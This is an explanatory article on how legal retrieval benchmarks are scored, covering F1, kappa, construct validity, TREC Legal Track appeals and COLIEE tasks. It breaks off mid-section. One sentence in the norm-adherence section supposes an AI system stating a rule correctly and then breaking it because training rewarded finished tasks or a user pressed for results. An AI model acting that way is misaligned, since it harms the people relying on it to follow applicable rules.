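# Legal retrieval tasks as scored benchmarks for AI legal reasoning and norm adherence

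## How legal retrieval is scored and what a score is meant to show

Legal retrieval means searching a large collection of statutes, judgments or other legal texts for the ones that bear on a question. Lawyers once did this with printed digests, then with search software, and now also with language models. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can search, read what they find and write an answer. Researchers compare retrieval systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys that let a program score any system's results in the same way.

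People use retrieval scores to choose search engines, but they also take a high score as a sign that a system can do legal research or reason about law. Some hope that a system able to find and apply rules will also follow them. These broader interpretations all need evidence beyond the score.

### A query, a collection and a key

*GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of Greek statute law, has the usual parts of a legal retrieval benchmark. Each of its 283 queries combines a legal question with the facts of a case, and its collection contains 6,308 statutory articles from 23 legal sources. A system reads a query and returns articles, either as an unordered set or as a list with those most likely to be correct first. The answer key, also called gold labels or ground truth, lists the articles that count as correct for each query. Queries have an average of 2.74 correct articles, with a median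 of 2 and a maximum of 27.

Every entry in a key is a relevance judgment, a decision that a document does or does not bear on a query, and benchmark builders take these judgments from different sources. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) uses the official key that the Polish Ministry of Justice publishes for its legal traineeship entrance examination, which names the article behind each right answer. For *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), law students looked for Canadian cases with ordinary legal search tools. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) uses the paragraphs that judges of the EU's Court of Justice cited in their own judgments. For *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded that court's normative acts against 46 search queries.

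Real questions from working lawyers are scarce in legal retrieval datasets. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) compares its own data with eight earlier datasets. None of the eight used real queries, and people had checked the correct answers by hand in only two.

### Precision, recall and F1

The standard measures, as Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* defines them, compare what a system returned with what the key contains:

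- precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned
- recall = correct items returned ÷ all correct items in the key
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and the answer key lists four relevant provisions. A system returns five provisions, three of which are in the key. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

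Plain accuracy, the share of all documents that the system sorts correctly, would be useless here because nearly every article is irrelevant to any given query. A program that returned nothing for the Greek queries would be right about more than 99.9% of the articles. The harmonic mean guards against high scores for a program that returns the whole collection. Such a program gets perfect recall, so the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, its F1 is 0.02%.

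F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users may value one more than the other. Someone browsing the web wants relevant results on the first page and does not care what else exists, while paralegals, in Stanford NLP's example, will read through a good deal of irrelevant material to avoid missing something. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court cases, favors recall by giving a system an evidence score of zero for any claim where fewer than half of the supporting cases appear among its first five results. The paper argues that research which misses most of the controlling precedents is useless, however precise the rest of it may be.

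That rule uses recall at k, the share of correct items that appear among the first k results of a ranked list. If a system finds three of the four correct provisions in the deposit example, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, recall at 3 is 2/4 and recall at 5 is 3/4. The cut-off can limit the maximum score, so a low score may be the best possible one. Recall at 10 cannot exceed 0.37 on the Greek query with 27 correct articles, and precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.20 on a query with two correct articles.

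Suppose a lawyer rereads the provision at rank 3, which counted as wrong, and finds that it does govern deposits and that the key's author overlooked it. The system's output has not changed, but the key now has five entries and the system has found four of them. If the lawyer had instead found an overlooked provision that the system also missed, the scores would have gone down.

| | Original key | Result at rank 3 proves relevant | A provision the system missed proves relevant |
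|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions in the key | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct among the five returned | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

One label changed F1 by 13 points in one direction or 7 in the other. When a query has only two or three correct articles, as in the Greek data, single labels routinely change its F1 by that much, although averaging over hundreds of queries reduces each label's effect on the overall score.

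Test collections normally miss some relevant documents, because nobody reads the whole collection for every query. Fernandes and colleagues had 14,469 documents and 46 queries, or about 666,000 possible pairs, and their experts judged 812 of them. In the usual method, called pooling, several search systems run each query and people judge only the documents ranked near the top. Scoring programs then treat all other documents as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) explains that this puts new kinds of search system at a disadvantage, because they find documents that no earlier system retrieved for judging. The same paper cites studies from 1998 in which the rankings of systems were still fairly reliable. The Brazilian experts in the Fernandes study, who knew the collection and could add anything the pool had missed, added only seven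 pairs.

Answer keys built from court citations omit more of the relevant paragraphs. For one part of their data, Rampisela and colleagues compared the Court's citations with the assessments of two legal experts, who had checked whether paragraphs retrieved by a search system contained the rule in the citing paragraph. The experts agreed that 409 pairs were relevant, and the Court had cited 78 of them. A judgment needs a few good authorities, not a complete list, so Rampisela and colleagues advise measuring precision near the top of the results rather than recall. But a system that returned a paragraph from one of the other 331 pairs would still lose points if it were scored only against the Court's citations.

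### Agreement between judges

If relevance were obvious, two people labelling the same documents would always agree. They do not, and the raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who each call most documents irrelevant will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed. P(E) is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance would produce.

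Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance* gives an example in which two judges assess 400 documents. They agree that 300 are relevant and 70 are irrelevant, so the observed agreement, P(A), is 370/400, or 0.925. One judge says "relevant" 80% of the time and the other 77.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, P(E), is 0.80 × 0.775 + 0.20 × 0.225, or 0.665. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.78. In legal collections, by contrast, most documents are usually irrelevant. If two lawyers each mark ten of 100 provisions as relevant and have five in common, they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 82, so kappa is only 0.44.

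Real agreement scores fall in this range. The two experts on EU case law reached 0.42. Kappa between pairs of the four Brazilian auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, in a version of the statistic that penalises a two-grade disagreement more than a one-grade one. Conventions for labelling these scores differ. Stanford NLP's rule of thumb treats anything below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation, while on the scale that Fernandes and colleagues use, 0.61 is already "substantial".

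When judges often disagree, a score may be unreliable, meaning that it would change if the measurement were repeated with other judges or in another run. Swapping one judge's labels for another's can change the absolute scores considerably, according to Stanford NLP, but has generally had little effect on which system scores higher. Fernandes and colleagues went further and replaced their experts with language models, which were more lenient. GPT-5 mini labeled 215 of the 812 pairs irrelevant, compared with 513 in the experts' combined key. Even so, the models' labels often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the experts' labels did on measures that reward a good result near the top of the list. The order was less stable for precision and recall at 10. When judges disagree, a claim that system A beats system B can therefore be more reliable than a claim that system A finds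 80% of the law.

### Three kinds of contested label

Kappa doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) separate careless errors, cases with no definite label because the guidelines are unclear, and legitimate differences of interpretation. The same division works for law, and the tenancy example can illustrate each kind with an invented case.

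Suppose an annotator makes a mistake on the question of how much notice ends a monthly tenancy. The annotator marks section 12, which deals with yearly tenancies, and overlooks section 21, which deals with monthly ones. When shown the text, the annotator admits the mistake at once.

Annotators can disagree because a question is unclear. For example, two annotators might be given the question of how long a tenant has to appeal. If one assumes an appeal against an eviction order and the other an appeal against a rent assessment, each marks the correct provision for the question they had in mind. A real example from the Brazilian data is the query "rules of procedure", which fits both the court's own rules and those of its training institute. Both sets also have amending acts that an annotator might count or leave out.

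When a point of law is disputed, two lawyers can read everything, make no mistakes, and still disagree about which decisions are relevant. Suppose a statute lets tenants withhold rent while a flat is "unfit for habitation". A tenant lives on the eighth floor, and the lift has been broken for a month. One lawyer reads "unfit" as covering access to the flat and marks an old decision about a blocked staircase as relevant. Another reads it as covering only the rooms themselves and leaves the decision out.

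Correcting a label fixes a mistake and rewriting a question fixes an ambiguity, but there is no similar fix for a disputed point. In adjudication, a senior person settles the disagreement and chooses a single label, but that label reflects whose view prevailed. Averaging can produce a grade that no expert gave. Fernandes and colleagues average their experts' grades and round the result, so two votes for "irrelevant" and two for "relevant" become "partially relevant". Bowman and Dahl also point out that, on disputed points, a model can learn from the training labels which reading annotators usually pick, and so outscore every individual annotator without understanding the material any better.

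Disputes of this kind are common in law. Legislators use general words such as "unfit" or "reasonable" because they cannot list every case in advance. Courts of equal rank decide the same point differently, and lawyers can cite either line until a higher court settles the point. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the meaning of a provision in one jurisdiction may depend on its meaning in another, and that the facts of a new case rarely match earlier ones, so lawyers must weigh precedents by how close the analogy is. A decision may match a query almost word for word and still be useless because a later court overruled it. If the later court only narrowed the decision, lawyers can disagree about how much of it still stands. Annotators need a policy even for the simpler situation in which the law has changed since a decision. The experts on EU case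 law did not mark a paragraph as irrelevant for that reason alone, but another team could defensibly have done so. Legal philosophers argue over whether a disputed question still has a single right answer, but a benchmark builder has a problem as soon as competent lawyers disagree on the answer.

### From a score to a claim about reasoning or conduct

Even if the judges agree perfectly, making the score reliable, it may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

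Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point in a formula: M(F) ∧ A → I. A measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and whoever draws the inference owes a statement of those assumptions and evidence for them. For a legal retrieval score that someone offers as a sign of lawful behaviour, the assumptions form a chain of four:

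1. The answer key is right.
2. The score reflects skill at finding authority, meaning the statutes and decisions that a court would follow or take into account.
3. Finding authority reflects legal reasoning.
4. Legal reasoning predicts norm adherence, which is acting in accordance with an applicable rule, as distinct from knowing or finding it.

Even official answer keys can omit correct answers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reviewed one system's apparent errors under a US Department of Labor key, and the system's measured accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Keys can also include too much. One dataset paired the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases with whatever the lawyers in those cases had cited, because paying experts would have cost too much. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) objects that in most instances no one could connect the two from the text alone. A key can also refer to law that is missing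 from the collection being searched. Researchers had to drop 27 of 300 Polish examination questions because the governing article was missing.

A high score may not show skill at finding authority, because a system can score well using clues it would not have in practice. A paragraph that cites a case usually names it, so a query copied from a judgment may contain the answer. When Rampisela and colleagues removed such traces from the queries, one word-matching method's score for finding the cited case fell from 0.657 to 0.557, on a scale that runs to 1 and gives more credit for results near the top. The same change raised scores on the task of finding the exact paragraph. The Polish questions begin by naming the statute that governs them, which leaves less for the system to find. A language model's training data may also contain test questions or answers, and this contamination can make the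 test measure memory instead of search.

A retrieval benchmark may not test legal reasoning, even though search and reasoning arguably go together in law. The experts consulted for *CanLegalRAGBench* called finding relevant cases the hardest step of legal research, and a searcher has to know how courts bind one another to reject a well-matched but overruled decision. On the EU data, however, a method that only counts and weights shared words scored 0.625 at finding the cited paragraph. When the researchers had neural networks re-order its results, the best of three scored 0.583, and the two built for legal text scored lower still. The networks had no training on this particular task and read only a limited stretch of text, so the comparison does not show what better ones could do, but it does show that a program with no knowledge of legal rules can earn a respectable score. Correct answers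 to legal questions are no safer as evidence of reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) warns that a model may reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps, and recommends assessing the result, the reasoning and the system's trustworthiness separately.

*Norm adherence.* Knowing a rule and following it are different things. An accountant can explain a reporting duty perfectly and still break it, and most drivers keep to the speed limit without being able to name the statute. An AI system may likewise state a rule correctly and then break it, because its training rewarded finished tasks or because a user presses for a result. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a parallel from psychology. Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed for people, and the scores correlated much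 as theory predicts. For instance, sexism correlated with racism at 0.47. Reynolds takes this as evidence about what the questionnaires measure, but it doesn't show how the same models then behaved in matching practical situations.

Even good evidence for each assumption would not guarantee that the whole chain holds. Reynolds gives an example in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers reviewing drafts from a search-based product catch 99% of the invented citations. A fifth of the finished memos could still omit a controlling case, because the model's test involved no searching and the lawyers were looking only for inventions. Both studies use the phrase "legal research" but measure different things. Combining results can also mislead when studies measure the same thing. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defects on average, but high-scoring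 systems mostly fail by omitting an authority, which is hard to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly fail by inventing one, which is easy to notice. The average then overstates how well review works for the systems that the benchmark ranks highest.

The same could happen between reasoning and norm adherence. If one study linked retrieval to reasoning on examination questions and another linked reasoning to good conduct in conversation, the two together would not predict how an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, would behave on a live website. Reynolds describes a more direct method, which is to sample the situation of interest and measure the outcome there. For norm adherence, that means giving a system a task in which a rule applies and recording what it does.

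## The TREC Legal Track: correcting disputed relevance judgments by appeal

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation of search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Legal Track, which began in 2006, tested searches for evidence in business records rather than searches for statutes or precedents. In American civil litigation, one side can send the other a discovery request, which demands all documents on some subject. The recipient must then search its own records and hand over everything "responsive", meaning everything the request covers. The Legal Track gave search systems this task. Legal retrieval benchmarks can learn from its answer key, which competing teams could challenge before a senior lawyer.

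Discovery also demands more recall than legal research usually does. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) notes that a lawyer looking for precedents seldom wants more than a handful of cases. A discovery request, by contrast, asks for all relevant documents. Lawyers can badly misjudge how much they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which the paper cites, lawyers searched 40,000 documents and believed they had retrieved about 75% of the relevant ones, when they had found only about 20%.

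### The Interactive Task, step by step

The track's Interactive Task introduced appeals in 2008, and the 2009 round is the best documented. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes how the organizers took 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron and wrote a mock complaint alleging securities fraud, accompanied by seven discovery requests, called topics. Topic 204, for example, was a request for everything about destroying or retaining documents, and topic 207 was a request for everything about football and gambling on it. Each topic had its own topic authority, a lawyer playing the senior attorney who must certify to a court that the client's response is complete. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, submitted 24 sets of results, or runs.

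1. Each team could question the topic authority for up to ten hours about what the request covered. It then classified the whole collection as relevant or not.
2. The organizers grouped the emails by which teams had returned them. Four runs on a topic give 16 possible groups, from emails that every run included to emails that none did. The organizers drew a random sample from each group, and sampled most thinly from the huge group that no team had returned.
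3. First-pass reviewers labeled the samples, 49,285 documents in all. Two professional review firms covered three topics, and 48 volunteers, mostly law students, covered the other four.
4. The teams received these labels with their provisional scores. They could appeal any label they thought wrong and give their grounds in writing.
5. The topic authority ruled on every appeal, with no second round. Labels that nobody appealed stood.
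6. The organizers scaled up the corrected samples to estimate each run's precision, recall and F1 over the whole collection.

The teams appealed 2,976 labels, about 6% of the total, and the topic authorities overturned 2,652 (89%) of them, according to *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012). The authorities overturned 29% of all the "responsive" labels reviewers had assigned, but under 3% of the "non-responsive" ones. The appeals also revealed that one reviewer had marked 64% of a batch as relevant, when the average for other batches was 9%. That reviewer had apparently been looking for documents that matched any of the seven requests, and the organizers discarded the batch.

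### What the corrections did to the scores

Hedin and colleagues published their sample counts from before and after the appeals, so readers can calculate both sets of scores. The table shows three topics. A "conflict" is a document that the team and the first-pass reviewer labeled differently.

| Topic | Team | Share of its conflicts appealed | F1 before appeals | F1 after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
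| 203 (financial forecasts) | University of Waterloo | 70% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| | ZL Technologies, full collection | 55% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| | University at Buffalo | 2% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | ZL Technologies, selected mailboxes | 45% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 204 (document destruction) | H5 | 98% | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 26% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| | Applied Discovery | 0% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 205 (energy schedules and bids) | Equivio | 68% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
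| | Clearwell Systems | 10% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| | Integreon | 0% | 0.26 | 0.27 |

On topic 204, the order of the teams stayed the same, but H5's score went from poor to excellent though its submission hadn't changed. On topic 205, Clearwell led by a wide margin under the first-pass labels, but Equivio overtook it after winning 925 of its 932 appeals. Among the sampled emails that only Clearwell had returned, the number counted as relevant fell from 417 to 157.

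A few labels can have this much effect because step 2 samples so thinly. On topic 203, each sampled email from the group that no team had returned stood for about 250 others. Reviewers called ten of these emails relevant, which added about 2,500 to the estimated total of 3,400 relevant emails in the collection. This lowered every team's recall until the topic authority reversed all ten labels. The track's Batch Task, a separate exercise for systems that learn from earlier labels, had no appeals to correct such errors. On one of its topics, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 95 under older labels to 26,404 under new ones, mostly because of three documents that the organizers thought were irrelevant.

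### Error or opinion?

A reversal rate of 89% could mean that the first-pass reviewers were careless, or that they and the topic authorities held different but reasonable views. Reviewers often disagreed with each other. In 2007, new reviewers relabeled a sample of documents from the 2006 track and accepted only 64% of those the first reviewers had called relevant.

Grossman and Cormack tried to separate the two explanations, and expected to find mostly borderline documents. They sampled up to 50 overturned labels for each topic and each direction of reversal. One of the two researchers then compared each document with the request and the topic authority's written guidelines. That researcher marked a document "arguable" if informed, reasonable people could disagree about it, and marked the rest clearly responsive or clearly non-responsive.

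| Topic authority's ruling | Authority clearly right | Arguable | Authority clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Changed to non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Many of the mistakes were obvious. A workshop version of the study, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (2011), reproduces an email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., which a contract attorney had marked non-responsive to the request about document destruction. A more arguable case was an email about deleting redundant copies of credit approval lists, which may or may not count as destruction.

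Grossman and Cormack also showed that disagreement does not prove that a question lacks a right answer. They asked eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, to pick out by eye which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case.

The main objection is that a study of successful appeals was bound to find few arguable documents. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), teams appealed only the labels they felt were inarguable errors. Grossman and Cormack believed instead that each stage of selection had concentrated the controversial documents. They also assumed that teams mostly agreed with the labels they left alone, since teams had the opportunity and the incentive to appeal.

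The track's figures count against that assumption. Across all 24 runs combined, teams appealed only about 18% of their conflicts with the first-pass reviewers, and for five runs they appealed none. Teams may have skipped an appeal because they saw that the reviewer was right, or because they thought the point too doubtful to be worth appealing. Nobody re-examined the documents that weren't appealed, so the cause of the remaining disagreement is unknown. The study supports the conclusion that most of the overturned labels were mistakes, which is narrower than the one it draws.

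The evidence against the human-error explanation is also inconclusive. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reanalyzed an older TREC collection in which three people had judged documents for the same 48 topics. The second and third assessors accepted about 50% and 60%, respectively, of the documents the first had called relevant. The chance of disagreement depended on how highly search systems had ranked a document, and the strength of this relationship varied markedly between topics. Either careless reading or differences of opinion could produce this pattern. The paper concludes that nobody knows how much disagreement comes from inattention, how much from different ideas of relevance and how much from different thresholds. *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, by Chandar, Webber and Carterette, more firmly attributes disagreement to differences in the notion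 of relevance itself.

*Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) suggests that documents whose first labels were overturned were harder to judge than the rest. Four law students and four library science students independently judged 100 documents on each of four topics. For topic 203, the topic authority had overturned the first label on half of the documents. Cohen's kappa between pairs of students ranged from −0.02 to 0.47 on those documents and from 0.26 to 0.77 on the others. Wang infers that difficulty explains part of the reviewers' error, though a difficult document may still have a right answer.

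Grossman and Cormack's most direct test of the topic authority used only ten documents. Grossman had been the authority for topic 204, and Cormack had marked nine of her rulings as arguable and one as wrong. She reread those ten documents without seeing the earlier labels. She repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. The documents were chosen because they were contentious, so the results don't give a general error rate, but they show that the same person may change her ruling on a close question after a second reading. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that neither was independent of the exercise, and they published the documents so that others could check their work.

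The written guidelines probably helped keep arguable documents rare. Under the guidelines for topic 207, for instance, a joke about football counted only if it referred to a particular player, team or game. Statutes rarely come with such specific instructions, and trained lawyers disagree about how to apply statutes, so the low share of arguable documents in this study may not hold for questions of law.

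### Why rankings can survive disagreement

The classic evidence that a change of judges affects scores more than rankings comes from Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, a study published in 2000. Voorhees scored the same systems with keys made from different assessors' judgments and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) gives the formula:

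τ = (P − Q) ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of systems, P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean in Voorhees's study was 0.938, and NIST's *Consistency*, a slide summarizing the work, reports similar results for other query sets, measures and types of assessor. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.938 means that the two rankings put about 3% of pairs in opposite orders, which is about 16 of the 528 pairs for 33 systems.

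Two systems can keep their order even when a different judge changes their scores. Suppose systems A and B each return 100 documents, and a lenient judge accepts 60 of A's and 45 of B's. A stricter judge accepts two-thirds as many from each, so A's precision drops from 0.60 to 0.40 and B's from 0.45 to 0.30. A still leads because both scores fell by the same proportion, but neither judge's figure can be called A's true precision. If the stricter judge had mainly rejected a kind of document that only A retrieves, B could have come out ahead. Averaging over many topics with different judges helps, since one judge's unusual reading then affects only a small part of the total.

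Recent results on legal material mostly agree with Voorhees. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) replaced the reference labels with machine-made ones on the Brazilian audit court's collection and on a second Brazilian collection. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90 to 0.93. But tau can be inflated by systems so weak that any set of labels would rank them last. In another test of machine-made labels, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the bottom 15 of 75 systems, and tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. About 8% of the remaining pairs of systems were then in a different order, which matters to someone choosing between two good systems.

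Stability also has conditions, and several studies have found or suspected cases where it breaks down:

- **Careless or unqualified judges.** Carterette and Soboroff, in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied assessors who make large, systematic errors, and found that average scores were robust but that system rankings could change considerably. Assessors who call too many documents relevant disrupt rankings more than strict ones do. Wang also cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which test collections were not fully robust to judges with very different levels of expertise.
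- **Few topics.** In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), second assessors relabeled only 28 combinations of topic and language. Tau ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.88, depending on the language and the measure, and some of that instability came from the small sample.
- **Systems shaped by particular people.** *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* warns that rankings may be less stable for runs that involve a lot of manual work, including the training of classifiers. A classifier trained on one assessor's labels learns that person's reading of the request. It therefore has an advantage when the same person supplies the key, and may lose it under another's.

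The Interactive Task did not meet most of the safe conditions. It scored each topic separately, with two to four runs per topic, and teams had shaped their runs by consulting the person who would decide the appeals. The change of winner on topic 205 therefore does not contradict Voorhees's result.

### What appeals leave uncorrected

Appeals correct only the labels that teams contest. On topic 206, which concerned contacts with financial analysts, one team filed no appeals and the other contested few of its conflicts. No run scored above 0.051, and Hedin and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusions from those scores. Even on topics where teams appealed thoroughly, no team had a reason to question a label if every team and the reviewer had made the same mistake. The published confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in unappealed labels.

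Teams that appealed a larger share of their conflicts tended to achieve a larger share of the possible improvement in F1 (correlation 0.862). Hedin and colleagues caution that persistence may not be the only cause, because a team that understood the topic authority well would both search better and choose better appeals. On topic 204, Applied Discovery appealed none of its 1,455 conflicts, so its final score of 0.12 may partly reflect uncorrected labels.

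Competition did guard against one bias in the Legal Track, because participants could challenge labels that favored a rival. Clearwell's score could therefore fall on appeal. If only one system's apparent errors are checked, every successful challenge turns an error into a correct answer, and the system's score can only rise. Any re-check that starts from a single AI system's output, such as the review of the US Department of Labor's answer key, has this bias.

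*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) nevertheless argues that a system can be right when the answer key is wrong. Voorhees had suggested 65% precision at 65% recall as a practical ceiling for retrieval, because people agree with one another only to about that level. Cormack and Grossman point to reported results well above that ceiling. If human labels are fallible observations of a fact, a good system can be more accurate than the person checking it. But if relevance is partly a matter of opinion, Bowman and Dahl's warning applies, and the system may only have learned one person's reading.

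The Interactive Task was designed to reward teams for reproducing a topic authority's conception of relevance across the collection. Topic authorities could take legal strategy and tactics into account when forming that conception. This is realistic for discovery, where one senior lawyer is responsible for the client's response. It is a weaker measure of how well teams find relevant documents in general, because another lawyer could have judged relevance differently and changed the scores.

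In 2010, the organizers made the answer key less dependent on teams' appeals. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* that the Interactive Task sent 10% of each topic's documents to more than one reviewer and used their agreement to estimate and correct for error. In the new Learning Task, three reviewers labeled every sampled document and the majority decided, so two careful reviewers could overrule a third's mistake.

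## COLIEE: court citations and exam answers as the answer key

COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, takes its answer keys from existing records. This avoids most of the work that reviewers and senior lawyers did for the TREC Legal Track in deciding which documents were relevant. The case-law key lists the cases that a Canadian judge cited, and the statute key comes from the Japanese bar examination. Researchers, mainly at Canadian and Japanese universities, have run the competition every year since 2014. It began with Japanese statutes and added Canadian case law in 2018 (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, *Summary of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023*, 2023).

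The 2026 competition had four main tasks. Tasks 2 and 4 are entailment tasks, in which a system decides whether a given legal text makes a statement true.

| Task | The system receives | The system returns | Best official result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Canadian judgment without its citations | The cases that the judgment cited | F1 of 0.422 |
| 2 | A conclusion from a judgment, and one case that the judgment cited | The paragraphs of the cited case that entail the conclusion | F1 of 0.490 |
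| 3 | A statement from the Japanese bar exam | A yes/no answer and the supporting articles of the Civil Code | 78 of 82 answers correct |
| 4 | The same statement and the correct articles | A yes/no answer | 79 of 82 answers correct |

In a pilot task, systems also predicted the outcomes of Japanese tort cases. The best official entry predicted 72.7% correctly. Defendants won 60.5% of the cases in the training data, so always predicting a defendant win would probably have scored within about 12 points of that entry.

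### Finding the cases a judge cited

COLIEE's 2024 rules define the correct cases for Task 1 as those that the query judgment cites. The organizers replace each citation with a placeholder, and the system has to work out from the rest of the text which cases the judge cited. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, who entered every task as a Durham University team, report in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) that the 2026 task had 400 test queries and 1,848 candidate cases.

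The organizers pool the results of all queries before they calculate F1, so a judgment that cites 20 cases contributes ten times as many entries to the key as one that cites two. The Durham team returned five cases per query, and its precision and recall imply that the key held about 1,750 citations, or 4.4 per query. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built by the NOWJ team from Vietnam National University in Hanoi. The system's F1 of 0.422 works out to about 1,740 suggested cases, of which about 736 were in the key.

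The best score was 0.300 in 2023 and 0.335 in 2025, but the rise is only a rough measure of progress because the test data change every year. In 2023, for instance, test queries had an average of 2.69 correct cases each, while training queries had 4.67, which misled any team that used the training data to decide how many cases to return. Goebel and colleagues explain that an outside partner supplies the data and that the organizers do not fully control them.

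Some of what helps a system in Task 1 has little to do with law. The Durham system gives each candidate case 34 numerical features and learns from past citations how to weigh them. The team added the features in groups and measured F1 on its development data, a set of labeled examples used for tuning:

| Features | F1 on development data |
|---|---|
| Word matching alone | 16.5% |
| Plus other measures of textual similarity | 27.6% |
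| Plus comparisons of paragraphs and sections | 29.4% |
| Plus citation counts | 30.5% |
| Plus dates | 31.2% |

Citation counts help because judges tend to cite cases that other judges have already cited often. Dates help because a judgment cannot cite a later one, and 82% of citations in the data go to cases between one and 15 years older. Neither requires understanding the dispute. Together they added 1.8 points, though each group's apparent share depends on the order in which the team added the groups. When the team removed two yes/no date features from the full system, F1 fell by 2.1 points. A separate filter, which discarded later cases and any match of a judgment with itself, added another 2.7 points.

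A human researcher would use some of these clues too, since a precedent must predate the case that cites it and a much-cited case is often important. But a system that favors much-cited cases will do well on an answer key made of citations even when a less-cited case is more relevant. The effect is modest in the Durham results, where measures of textual similarity contributed far more than dates and citation counts.

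NOWJ's system discards every candidate that is itself a test query, because judgments in the dataset rarely cite those. This clue exists only inside the benchmark. The system also estimates how many cases each judgment cited, partly from the judgment's length and year, and cuts off its list of results accordingly. This is a sensible way to raise F1, but a lawyer with a new problem has no finished judgment on which to base the estimate.

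A Task 1 query contains the judge's account of the facts and the law, written after somebody had found the authorities. The citations are removed, but the discussion of the cited cases may remain. *CanLegalRAGBench* describes tasks of this type as artificial and instead uses questions written in the style of lawyers and laypeople. Those questions are also synthetic, because real ones are confidential, but they don't assume that a judgment has already been written.

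Success on one citation key may not carry over to another. Rampisela and colleagues tried several neural networks on EU case law, including SAILER, which had extra training on COLIEE data. Re-ordering results with SAILER lowered the score for finding cited cases from 0.447 to 0.312. SAILER read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each case, so the drop may be due more to the length of the documents than to its training on Canadian law.

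### When the number of correct answers changes

Task 2 shows how much a score can depend on an assumption about the answer key. In the Durham team's development data, conclusions averaged 1.22 correct paragraphs each, and 80% had exactly one. The team therefore told its language models to select at most one paragraph. In the 2026 test, the average was 2.94, and 95% of the 100 conclusions had more than one correct paragraph.

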